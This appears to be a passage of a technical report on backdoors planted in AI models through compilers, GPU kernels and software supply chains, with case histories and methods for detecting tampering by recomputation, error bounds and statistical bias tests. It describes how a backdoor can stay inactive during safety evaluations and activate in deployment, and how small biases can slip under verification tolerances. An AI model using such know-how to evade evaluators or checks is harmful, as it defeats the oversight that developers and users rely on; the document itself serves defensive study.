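| Defence | Attacker's answer before compilation | Attacker's answer after compilation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 85% | None |
| Random noise in the input | 38% | 47% | Accuracy on ordinary questions drops to about 96% on average, and to 83% for one model |
| Higher numerical precision | 77% | 77% | More memory and time for every answer |
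| Further training on clean examples | 0.4% | 0.6% | Trusted examples, a short training run and a new evaluation of the changed model |

At higher precision, the original and compiled models behaved almost identically, as expected with smaller rounding errors, but both usually gave the attacker's answer. The backdoor was still in the weights and no longer depended on the compiler. This makes it easier to find, because a tester who happens on the trigger will see its effect without compiling the model.

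Further training worked best here, but less well elsewhere. In three of Chen and colleagues' image models, it lowered the trigger's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with about 10%, 10% and 1% by chance. A single step of further training removed at least 94% of Möller and colleagues' backdoors, which rely on a delicate tie. None of these attackers tried to make their backdoors resist further training.

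### Why this is easier than shaping what a model learns

ImpNet puts the whole backdoor into the compiled code. In the attacks with honest compilers, the backdoor is in the weights, and the compiler or GPU only introduces a tiny difference that activates it. Because the attackers controlled the model, they could measure this difference first, adjust the weights to it, and try again until the attack worked.

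These experiments show that small rounding differences can be harmful. Every kernel in the compiled model does its arithmetic correctly, so each would pass a comparison with a reference even while the trigger was present. Together, the rounding differences can still determine the model's answer.

But they don't show that a compiler could shape what a model learns in training. A rounding difference only has to change one yes-or-no decision to activate a prepared backdoor. To teach a model a new behaviour, a compiler's errors would have to push many weights in the right directions at once, and the model would not have been prepared to amplify those errors.

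### If evaluation and deployment use different code

Developers often test a model in ordinary PyTorch and then serve it with faster software, sometimes on a different GPU and at lower precision. The evaluation covers the model's weights but not the code used to serve them. This usually matters little for a model without a backdoor. A language model's individual answers may differ, but its overall scores remain similar.

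With a prepared model, a laboratory might run every safety test on a version in which the backdoor is inactive, then activate it by deploying the model. An insider would be well placed to arrange this, because they may know the software set-ups for both testing and deployment and have access to the weights. An outsider who publishes a model can guess that many users will compile it with a popular tool.

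Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing the exact compiled version that users will get, on the same type of GPU. They would still need to find the trigger, but their search tools would at least be examining a model in which the trigger works. They would also have to repeat the tests after changes to the compiler, driver or hardware, since an attacker can tailor a backdoor to a single configuration. The number of inputs that the GPU processes together can also matter. When Möller and colleagues changed only that number, some of their backdoors stopped working and others were unaffected.

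Engineers can also run a sample of real requests through both the deployed version and a separately compiled reference. Unlike test questions, which almost never contain the trigger, real requests contain it whenever the attacker uses it. Untampered versions of a model disagree mainly when two answers are nearly tied, so engineers should investigate any case in which the two versions give different answers with high confidence. This could expose ImpNet or a backdoor like Wang and colleagues', if the attacker used it often enough to appear in the sample. It would not distinguish Möller and colleagues' attack from ordinary disagreements, because that attack relies on a near-tie.

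If the evaluated and deployed versions of a model produced bit-identical outputs for every input, rounding differences between them could not activate a backdoor. But using the same compiler for both would not protect against a malicious compiler, which could put the same backdoor into both. The reference version used to check outputs on real requests should therefore come from a different compiler.

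## Have these layers been wrong or tampered with before, and how was it noticed?

Someone who tampers with training software needs the change to go unnoticed at least until the run ends. Past faults in compilers and kernels, and past attacks on the packages that deliver them, give a rough idea of how long such a change could go unnoticed.

### A compiler fault in Claude's text generation

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes gave worse answers than usual. One cause was a fault in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPUs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, its engineers had seen a related problem months earlier and unknowingly masked the fault.

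Claude picks each token at random from the most probable ones, typically those that together account for 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. The models are too large for one TPU, so sorting the probabilities requires many chips to work together. In December 2024, engineers discovered that the most probable token occasionally disappeared from the candidates. They saw this at temperature zero, where the model should always choose that token, and deployed a workaround.

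The cause was a mismatch in precision. Claude computed the probabilities in bf16, but part of the TPU works natively in fp32, so XLA converted some operations to fp32 to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then sometimes disagreed. For example, if the highest probability is 0.501 in fp32, it rounds to 0.5 in bf16, so a step that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.501 can discard the most probable one. XLA was working as designed, because the setting that allows such conversions is on by default.

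In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code that removed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. This exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had masked, possibly for as long as eight months. The code that ran Claude used a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and on TPUs the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

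Engineers struggled to reproduce the bug. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on a CPU.

Anthropic dates the deployment to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. It confirmed the bug only in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the fault lasted about ten days, until the company reversed the change on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. Engineers could not reproduce the problem in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change as a precaution.

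Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small part of the service first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single wrong word and partly because the evaluation scores were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Two unrelated faults made the complaints harder to interpret. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

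Anthropic has since switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, with little loss of speed, and runs some additional operations in fp32. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working code from broken code, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live service. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. A test comparing the approximate method with an exact one might have caught the bug, but only if it used an affected batch size and the same surrounding operations.

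This fault affected text generation, not training. But in reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it has generated, so a similar fault could also affect the weights. It might take longer to find there, because gradients don't have millions of readers who could complain about errors, as Claude's answers do.

### Wrong gradients in training runs

A fault at ByteDance shows how small a training error can be when it first occurs. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on about a thousand GPUs that trained a model on text and images. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert went off because the size of the gradient looked abnormal. Expert engineers spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping kernels without making progress.

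The fault was a race condition in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding rows, meaning that the kernel's result depended on which of several threads finished first. It corrupted a few rows on one GPU, and only when rare patterns of tokens appeared. The faulty run had exactly the same loss as a correct one at step 3,080, but differed by 0.00001, or about two parts in a million, at step 3,081. The wrong weights then affected later computations, and by the time the loss curves visibly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong numbers.

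This accidental fault occurred in one of the few kernels that receive token numbers and did not affect most inputs, both of which an attacker would want. Its effect on the gradient eventually set off an alert, but a carefully chosen change might avoid triggering one.

The engineers eventually found the cause with OpGuard, a tool that compares two runs bit for bit. In eight months at ByteDance, it helped diagnose 20 faults in production, including 11 that engineers had previously tried and failed to diagnose. So even a company that monitors its training closely can have many silent faults at once.

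Compilers cause similar problems. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 116 confirmed bugs, reported over two years, that made `torch.compile` produce wrong results without an error message. One such bug stopped the language model OLMo from converging during training. Wrong results from `torch.compile` made up 19.2% of the problems that PyTorch's developers gave high priority in the year to April 2025, nearly as large a share as crashes. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark, and none of those that arose while the compiler was recording the model's operations.

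Users sometimes notice a compiler fault because results change when they turn on a second compiler. In *Model only converges when wrapped in `torch.compile`*, a PyTorch user reported a model that learned only when `torch.compile` was on. It failed otherwise because `torch.jit.script`, an older PyTorch compiler used for part of the model, was computing wrong gradients. With `torch.jit.script` removed, the model trained normally whether or not `torch.compile` was on.

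NVIDIA has also corrected wrong results in cuDNN. According to the *Release Notes*, the fp8 attention kernel gave wrong results in the forward pass from version 9.1.1 until NVIDIA fixed it in 9.2.1. In version 9.7.1, NVIDIA fixed four variants of a convolution kernel that computed incorrect weight gradients. Another fix concerned convolution results on Hopper GPUs, including in the backward pass. The notes for version 9.28.1 still list a combination of operations for which matrix multiplication "might produce incorrect results".

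These entries describe the conditions under which a kernel fails, but not how anyone noticed or which models had trained on wrong numbers. If an insider's deliberate error occurred only with unusual shapes or settings, the insider could pass it off as another bug of this kind if someone found it.

### Attacks on the delivery route

Attackers have also tampered with packages that AI developers install. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called `torchtriton` to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers install software from. PyTorch distributed a package of the same name, containing the Triton compiler, through its own index. The installation tool, pip, gave priority to PyPI, so people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux got the attacker's package.

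The altered package collected login names, environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. It ran only when a program imported Triton. PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December and warned everyone who had installed a nightly version since 25 December. Stable versions were not affected. The attacker had replaced a kernel compiler on other people's machines, but used this access to steal data rather than to tamper with training.

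The attack on XZ Utils, a collection of compression tools for Linux, took much more preparation. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and gradually became a maintainer. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on certain Linux servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

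Part of the backdoor was in binary test files, which reviewers had little reason to examine. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, so anyone who read the public repository would have missed it. The script also checked that it was running in a Debian or RPM package build, which made the backdoor harder to reproduce elsewhere.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the xz backdoor by accident. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that SSH logins were using too much processor time, with a failed login taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that a tool that looks for memory errors was reporting problems. He notified Linux distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the release, when the backdoor had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux systems. If the backdoor had been faster, it might have spread much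 further.

On 24 March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs send requests to models from many companies (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026; FutureSearch, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*). Two malicious versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and SSH keys and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used to check its code.

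A programming mistake exposed the malware. The malicious code started a new Python process, which ran the same code and started another, until an engineer's machine at FutureSearch crashed. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after upload, and PyPI quarantined the packages 2 hours 32 minutes after upload. They were downloaded more than 119,000 times before the quarantine. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI received the reports and carried out the quarantine.

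After the attack, PyPI recommended waiting a few days before installing new releases, so that security researchers have time to find malware. Waiting would help against an attack that crashes machines or contacts an unknown server, but it would do little against a slightly biased kernel, because a few more days of use would not make the bias visible.

None of these three attacks is known to have altered training arithmetic, and LiteLLM is not part of the software that computes a model's weights. But the same routes could deliver a modified kernel library. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) also describes weaknesses in the automated build system of TensorFlow, another training framework, that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases.

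### Altered cuBLAS code in GPU memory

The cuBLAS experiment by Lin and colleagues did change a vendor's arithmetic. A memory fault gave them write access to the GPU, and they altered one branch, an instruction that determines which code runs next. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80% to about 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Running time changed by about 6.6% at most, so a user who monitored only speed would probably not have noticed.

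A checksum of the library file would not have revealed the change either, because the file on disk was still the original. The altered code existed only in GPU memory, which users normally cannot inspect. It would disappear when the program next loaded cuBLAS, which would be a drawback for someone trying to influence a long training run, since such runs restart after hardware failures.

Lin and colleagues used a workstation GPU with error correction switched off. Researchers had not yet demonstrated the memory fault on the type of memory in most data-centre GPUs. The fall in accuracy would be obvious to anyone who measured it, and the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could use the same method to produce a small, useful bias.

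### Compiled-kernel caches and AI-written kernels

An attacker might not need to alter a library or compiler if a laboratory reuses previously compiled kernels. The PyTorch developer ezyang (2025) explains that `torch.compile` can store its results locally and in a remote cache to avoid repeating the work. Someone with permission to write to a shared cache could, in principle, replace a kernel there. Every machine that fetched it would then run the altered code, even though the source code and compiler were clean. Engineers could protect against this by signing cache entries and recompiling a sample of them for comparison.

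Faulty caching has caused silent errors. Five of the 116 bugs that Li and colleagues studied came from the compiler reusing a stored graph that no longer matched the model.

Training and text generation can also share compiled code through a cache. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system that makes this possible by using one model definition for both. Sharing code removes some differences between training and generation, but if both use the same tampered kernel, comparing their outputs will not reveal it.

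Who reads a kernel before a laboratory uses it also matters. Outsiders can review the kernels that NVIDIA publishes as source code, such as the one for the backward pass of attention on Blackwell GPUs, which NVIDIA's *v1.22.0 release* extended to larger attention heads. But a compiler such as TorchInductor generates new kernels for each model, and engineers have little reason to read them unless something goes wrong.

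Kernels written by AI raise the same problem if engineers approve them only because they are fast and pass a numerical test. The model that wrote the kernel is then another possible source of tampering, as is anyone who put a backdoor in that model. AI can also help with checking. Li and colleagues used a language model to modify existing tests for `torch.compile` and found 23 new bugs, all confirmed by PyTorch's developers. They were looking for accidental errors, however, and someone could design a deliberate one to pass such tests.

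### How long a deliberate change could last

The table compares the cases for which the timing is known at least roughly.

| Case | What changed | How someone noticed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLA at Anthropic, 2025 | Claude sometimes lost its most likely next token | User complaints led to an investigation | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, after a workaround had masked the bug for up to eight months |
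| Embedding kernel at ByteDance | A few gradients were wrong for rare token patterns | An alert on the size of the gradient | More than 3,000 steps into the run, followed by five days of unsuccessful searching |
| `torchtriton`, 2022 | A package stole files and keys | PyTorch gives no details | Up to 5 days |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A backdoor gave access to servers | Slow logins and memory errors | 33 days after release |
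| LiteLLM, 2026 | A package stole credentials | The malware crashed a machine | 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report |

The time it took to detect data theft is probably a poor guide to how long it would take to detect tampering with arithmetic. A thief has to read files and send them somewhere, which security software can detect. A biased kernel only has to return slightly different numbers to a program that already uses its output. It wouldn't need to contact a server, and if it were well written, it wouldn't crash or slow down the machine.

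The numerical faults are more informative, and some of them lasted much longer. The FlashAttention failure in nanoGPT went unexplained for more than two years, even though its symptoms were obvious. A change with no obvious symptoms could plausibly last longer than a training run of two or three months, and the finished model would keep its effects even if someone later replaced the library.

These cases probably make faults look easier to find than they are, because the table can only include faults that someone noticed. The XZ Utils and LiteLLM attacks also reached many users who could discover them by chance, while a library altered for a single laboratory would reach fewer.

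## Can a check that allows for rounding error catch tampering?

Engineers can check a suspect kernel by repeating part of its work and checking that the results match within a tolerance. This can catch tampering that changes the numbers a lot. To catch small errors biased in one direction, they need to repeat the work with different code and look at the direction of the errors as well as their size.

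### Repeating the work with different code

The training program saves the weights and the optimizer's state at intervals and records which data it used. A checker later loads one saved state, repeats the next few steps and measures how far the result is from the next saved state. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that checkers repeat short stretches because two honest runs that start from different random weights end in different, equally valid models, while a few steps from the same weights and the same batches should differ only by rounding.

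The easiest way to repeat a training step is to run the same script again on the same type of GPU. This would expose edits to the saved weights, but not a tampered library. If a tampered cuBLAS adds 0.001 to an entry of the gradient in the original run, it adds 0.001 in the repeat as well, so comparing the two runs doesn't reveal the change. The result used for comparison therefore has to come from code that the suspected attacker could not have altered.

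A multiplication on a CPU is a good reference because it uses neither cuBLAS nor ptxas. *Hawkeye* considers an auditor who tries to check GPU results on a CPU and gets different numbers, partly because NVIDIA doesn't document how its tensor cores round. Other references share more code with the original. A Triton kernel avoids cuBLAS but still passes through ptxas on an NVIDIA GPU, and a higher-precision multiplication in PyTorch normally calls cuBLAS again. Even on a CPU, PyTorch is a poor reference if the PyTorch package itself is under suspicion.

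Engineers can compare single kernels or complete training steps. Comparing single kernels makes a fault easier to locate but misses tampering that happens between kernels, as in the AiSPY attack.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed checking training by repeating parts of it, so that developers could prove they had trained a model and not stolen it. The verifier repeated the stretches in which the weights had moved furthest and accepted any result within a set distance of the developer's. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that cheats could exploit this tolerance to forge proofs with little computation, and could influence which stretches the verifier checked. Checking the largest movements would also be a bad way to look for a biased kernel, because a small bias doesn't make any stretch stand out.

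### How tight the limit can be

*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimated that programmers had loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. One test in the model-serving program vLLM allowed a relative difference of 50% plus an absolute difference of 0.5, and a kernel that read from the wrong place in memory passed it.

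Shi built a tool that calculates a separate error limit for every number in a kernel's output. Programmers describe the operation and state where the kernel may round, and the tool works out how much error that rounding could cause on the given inputs. In tests on 13 Triton kernels, it caught 116 of 124 deliberately inserted faults on one GPU, while four sets of fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs.

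The tool also checks the last rounding separately, which leaves an attacker far less freedom. Suppose a kernel adds in fp32, and the sum before the last rounding must lie between 256.3 and 256.5. The only correct bf16 result is 256, but PyTorch's default test would also accept several neighbouring values. The tool accepts two results only when the sum is so close to the halfway point between two bf16 values that untampered kernels might round it either way.

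*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures the limit instead of calculating it. The tool looks for bugs in distributed training, in which many GPUs share the work on one model. It first trains a small version of the model for one step on a single GPU, then repeats the step with the inputs changed by about one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much the model amplifies rounding errors at each layer, and the tool bases its thresholds on that difference. It then runs the distributed version on the original inputs and compares the activations, gradients and updated weights with those of the first run.

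In bf16, the differences caused by rounding alone stayed close to the size of a single rounding error, even in a model with 128 layers. The errors from two bugs that Jiang and colleagues examined were about 100 times as large. One of these bugs took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to change the loss by 3%, but the tool found it in 54 seconds from a single step. The tool detected 14 bugs in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for distributed training, and a companion library. Eleven were already known, and NVIDIA confirmed the other three.

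These bugs were in the code that divides the work among GPUs. One of them left copies of the same weights out of sync. The single-GPU reference runs on the same kind of kernels as the distributed version, so a tampered cuBLAS could affect both in the same way. The factor of 100 is also typical only of accidental bugs, because an attacker who knew the threshold would try to stay below it.

### Worst-case bounds and measured thresholds

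*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested what such an attacker could achieve. Its system lets a customer dispute an answer that a cloud company computed with a published model. If the customer's own run gives a noticeably different result, the two sides compare intermediate results until they find the single operation they disagree on. They then check that operation against one of two kinds of limit.

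The first kind comes from theory. If a kernel adds n numbers x₁ to xₙ in floating point, the error of the sum is at most about

n·u·(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, 1/16,777,216 in fp32. For 4,096 numbers of size 1 with random signs, the bound works out at exactly 1, while the sum itself is typically about 64. The bound holds for any order of addition, but it is generous because it assumes that every rounding goes in the same direction. If the rounding errors are random, they mostly cancel, and n can be replaced by 4√n at a confidence of more than 99.9%. This probabilistic bound allows an error of 1/16 in the same example.

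The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA GPU and recorded how far the results of each operation differed between GPUs. They sorted these differences by size, took the largest value seen at each percentile and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

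The attack added small changes to the results of a model's operations. These changes were optimised to make the model give a chosen wrong answer while every change stayed within the limit. The table shows the highest success rate among the groups of target answers.

| Model | Worst-case bound | Probabilistic bound | Measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (text classifier) | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
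| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 12.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Yao and colleagues attribute a 2.4% attack success rate to worst-case bounds, but in their results that figure is for the probabilistic bound. The worst-case bound lets far more attacks through. With measured thresholds, no attack succeeded in 1,250 attempts per model, even after they tripled the thresholds. This result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.2%.

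The tests covered only inference (running a finished model) in fp32. Most training uses less precise arithmetic, and small changes can accumulate in the weights, so an attacker doesn't need to change an answer in one pass. The thresholds also come from NVIDIA's own kernels. If a tampered library made the same error on all four GPUs, the measured differences would not include it, and a checker who used the same library would reproduce the error.

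### Checking blocks of a training run

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks training by recomputing it with different code. It is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps, such as four layers for eight steps. The company saves the activations and gradients that cross the edges of each block, and the weights and optimizer state at its start and end. It sends the customer a cryptographic fingerprint of everything it saves, so it can't change the records later.

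After training, the customer chooses some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment (a protected area of a CPU that even the machine's owner can't tamper with) loads each chosen block's saved inputs, repeats the computation and checks whether the results match within a tolerance. A laboratory that suspects cuBLAS may not need the protected area, but it would benefit from the CPU running different code.

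Checking everything would be slow. For the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, a training run of 76 seconds produced more than a hundred blocks, and each took 48 seconds to check. The customer therefore checks a random sample. If an attacker alters k of N blocks and the customer checks m, the probability that every checked block is clean is

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with m factors.

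Suppose the attacker alters 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten of them (1%). The chance that the customer misses every altered block is 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 0.35, so the customer has about a 65% chance of checking at least one. The chance of detection falls quickly if the attacker alters fewer blocks.

| Altered blocks out of 1,000 | Chance of checking one, if the customer checks 10 | Chance of checking one, if the customer checks 100 |
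|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |

The customer has to choose the blocks after the company has sent the fingerprints. Otherwise the company could limit its tampering to blocks that it knew the customer would not check.

A kernel that is biased in every step alters every block, so even a single check would cover an altered block. Whether the check detects the tampering depends entirely on how much rounding error it tolerates. Sampling matters more for a kernel that alters results only when a marked example appears, because such a kernel might affect very few blocks.

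Jin and colleagues also tested whether harmful changes to activations could stay within the tolerance. In bf16 they often could, because the changes needed to make a model give a wrong answer were in many cases no larger than the normal difference between the GPU's result and the CPU's. In fp32 the normal difference was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so even the smallest harmful change was detectable. The weakness in bf16 also applies to training, because once the company has saved an altered activation, the check of the next block treats it as a correct input.

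Harmful changes to the weights were much easier to detect. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a model's weights that would plant a backdoor or make the model answer one question wrongly. They made the attack easier by letting the attacker change every weight and requiring the attack to work on only one example. Even so, in bf16 the necessary change was orders of magnitude larger than the difference normally caused by recomputing a block.

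### A small change in every step

In that test, the attacker changed the weights once, but a biased kernel could make a much smaller change in every step. Suppose a backdoor requires a change 1,000 times as large as the tolerance for one block of eight steps. The kernel could add a thousandth of that change in each block and finish in 8,000 steps without exceeding the tolerance in any block. The check never measures the total, because it starts each block from the saved weights, which already contain the earlier changes. Jin and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and ordinary training might undo part of the change, as it does with other biases.

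*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by adding up small differences across steps. The method is for training with differential privacy, in which the software limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one example. A GPU computes the gradients, and a protected CPU program secretly picks about 10% of the steps and repeats them with its own code. The program adds every difference it finds to a running total, including those small enough to be rounding errors, and stops the run if the total exceeds a fixed budget. When a difference is unusually large, the program recomputes the step in 64-bit arithmetic to check whether its own rounding was the cause.

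Because the GPU can't predict which steps the CPU will check, the ledger also limits the total difference across the unchecked steps. In runs of roughly 5,600 to 15,000 steps, the tolerated differences for the language model GPT-2 could add up to at most 9.5 times the largest gradient allowed in one step. The chance that a run exceeds this total and still passes is at most 5%. Tampering within the tolerance could therefore achieve about as much as forging ten complete steps. The whole system slowed the training of language models by 4 to 15%.

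It is unclear how much harm an attacker could do within that budget. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, forging 50 steps improved a model's scores by less than one point on five of six tasks, but the forger was trying to improve accuracy, not plant a backdoor. The ledger must also allow for ordinary rounding errors. It adds up the sizes of the differences and ignores their direction, so a bias much smaller than the ordinary errors would hardly change the total.

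All the checks described so far can miss a small bias added to every result. Suppose honest errors have a spread of s, and an attacker adds a bias of s/100 to each. The typical size of an error rises from s to √(s² + s²/10,000), an increase of 0.005%, which is too small for any practical limit on error size to detect.

### Averaging the errors

Averaging the signed errors is a far more sensitive test for bias than looking at their size. To compute this average, engineers save a kernel's inputs during training and use them to calculate the correct result on a CPU in 64-bit arithmetic. They subtract that result from the kernel's output, entry by entry, and average the signed differences.

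If the errors of an honest kernel are independent and average zero, the mean of n errors typically differs from zero by s/√n, its standard error. A bias of b shifts the mean by b. The shift equals five standard errors when b = 5s/√n, or

n = 25·(s/b)².

Engineers need about 250,000 independent values to detect a bias equal to 1% of the spread of the rounding errors. A single 4,096-by-4,096 result matrix has 16.8 million values.

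| Bias | Values needed | Number of 4,096 by 4,096 results |
|---|---|---|
| s/10 | 2,500 | 0.00015 |
| s/100 | 250,000 | 0.015 |
| s/1,000 | 25 million | 1.5 |
| s/10,000 | 2.5 billion | 149 |

A kernel that hasn't been tampered with would exceed a limit of five standard errors by chance about once in 1.7 million tests, so a laboratory could test thousands of results without expecting a false alarm. The test would miss a bias exactly at the limit half the time, but would catch it in about 98% of cases with twice as many values.

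The test could detect a bias as small as an attacker might need. By the earlier estimate for the Adam optimizer, changing a weight by 0.001 over 100,000 training steps requires an average error of about 1/30,000 of the gradient's typical size. Rounding to bf16 causes errors with a spread of about 1/600 of the number itself, so the attacker's bias would be about 2% of that spread. The test would need only 62,500 values to find it. If the kernel returned gradients in fp32, the same bias would be much larger than the rounding error, and checking the size of the error against a well-chosen limit might be enough.

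### When the biases have different signs

The simple average works only if the bias has the same sign in most entries. An attacker who wants to teach a model a particular behaviour would probably have to increase some weights and decrease others. If the two groups are about equally large, the biases cancel in the average and the test doesn't detect them.

Engineers who knew the pattern of signs could reverse the sign of every entry that the attacker pushes down and then average as before. Engineers who don't know the pattern can instead compare errors from different steps, provided that the attacker pushes each weight in the same direction every time. They take the errors in the same weight gradient at two steps, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. Rounding errors give products with random signs, whose sum is typically about 4,096·s² for a matrix of this size. A constant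 bias adds b² for every entry, whether the bias is positive or negative. With b = s/100, this adds up to about 1,700·s², too little to stand out in one pair of steps. But 18 steps give 153 pairs, and the combined result is just over five standard errors. For a bias of s/1,000, engineers would need about 1,700 steps to get the same result.

This method fails if the pattern changes from step to step. But such changes weaken the attack, since pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel in the weights too. Software that computed a new direction from the current weights might avoid that cancellation, but it would have to do much more than return slightly wrong sums.

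### When the tested inputs don't show the bias

Both versions of the test can also detect a bias only if it appears on the inputs that engineers choose. Inputs saved from the actual run are better than random numbers, which are a poor choice, as the FlashAttention-3 failure showed. The training program should save inputs for steps that someone picks afterwards or at random, so that a tampered library can't give correct results only on the steps that will be checked.

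A bias that affects only a few entries is harder to find. If 1% of the entries are biased, the average shifts by a hundredth as much, and the test needs 10,000 times as many values. For a bias of s/100 in the affected entries, that means 2.5 billion values, or 149 result matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. If a kernel alters its results only when a marked example appears, and none of the saved steps contains one, testing more values from those steps won't reveal the tampering. Engineers can improve their chances by testing groups of entries separately, for instance by token in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding rows.

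### Honest kernels are biased too

The calculation also assumed that an untampered kernel's errors average zero. They don't quite, partly because tensor cores truncate. In tests by Shi, a correct kernel for one part of the attention computation erred in the same direction in every run. Several correct normalisation kernels erred in one direction in 56 to 64% of runs, where unbiased errors would give 50%. Shi concludes that any test combining many runs must allow for such biases, and leaves designing such a test to future work.

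Errors can also be less independent than they look. Shi gives an example in which a kernel rounds one number and then uses it 4,096 times. The total error is 8, but a calculation that treats the 4,096 errors as independent puts the limit at 1.42. A test based on that calculation would flag this kernel every time, even if nobody had tampered with it.

Engineers would therefore have to measure the normal bias first, using a kernel from an independent source on the same type of GPU, and look for departures from it. They could detect only departures larger than their uncertainty about the normal bias. An alarm would not prove tampering, because a bias can also be accidental. The bias that ruined GPT-2 training runs was an accident, though engineers would still have wanted to know about it.

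*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that unverifiable rounding errors may let someone secretly modify training software, and that statistical checks can limit this opportunity but not eliminate it. An exact replay would eliminate it if independently written code could reproduce every bit.

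## Can training be repeated bit for bit, so that no error has to be allowed?

If two machines can run the same training step and agree in every bit, no error has to be allowed when comparing them, and even one altered digit in one weight counts as a mismatch. Engineers have trained language models this way, but so far only small ones or for short runs. The evidence a match gives about tampering in a library depends on whether the second machine runs the same library.

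### Why repeating a run on the same software is not enough

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software, and bitwise reproducible if it gives the same bits on different kinds of machine or from independently written code. Donaghy and colleagues point out that people often confuse the two, and that the "deterministic mode" of most frameworks provides only determinism. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch guarantees even determinism only within one release on one platform.

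A tampered kernel can be deterministic, so a rerun with the same library would repeat its errors exactly. Using a different card of the same type doesn't expose the errors either. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that rented cards of the same type gave identical outputs without any special settings. Their outputs would still have matched if all of them had run the same tampered library.

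If training is deterministic, rerunning it on a second machine does expose tampering that is present on only one of the two. Lin and colleagues altered cuBLAS in the memory of a single GPU, so a deterministic rerun on a clean machine would have produced different bits. A rerun would expose a faulty chip in the same way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, gives debugging hardware and software as a reason to train deterministically.

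DeepSeek's kernels are also batch-invariant, which means that the bits computed for a token don't depend on where in a batch the token sits. The company wants pretraining, later training and everyday use of the model to agree bit for bit, which cuBLAS cannot guarantee. Yang and colleagues add that, by default, DeepSeek's compiler turns off "fast-math", a setting that lets compilers rearrange arithmetic for speed. These measures make runs repeatable, but a rerun would use the same in-house kernels and repeat any change that an insider had made to them.

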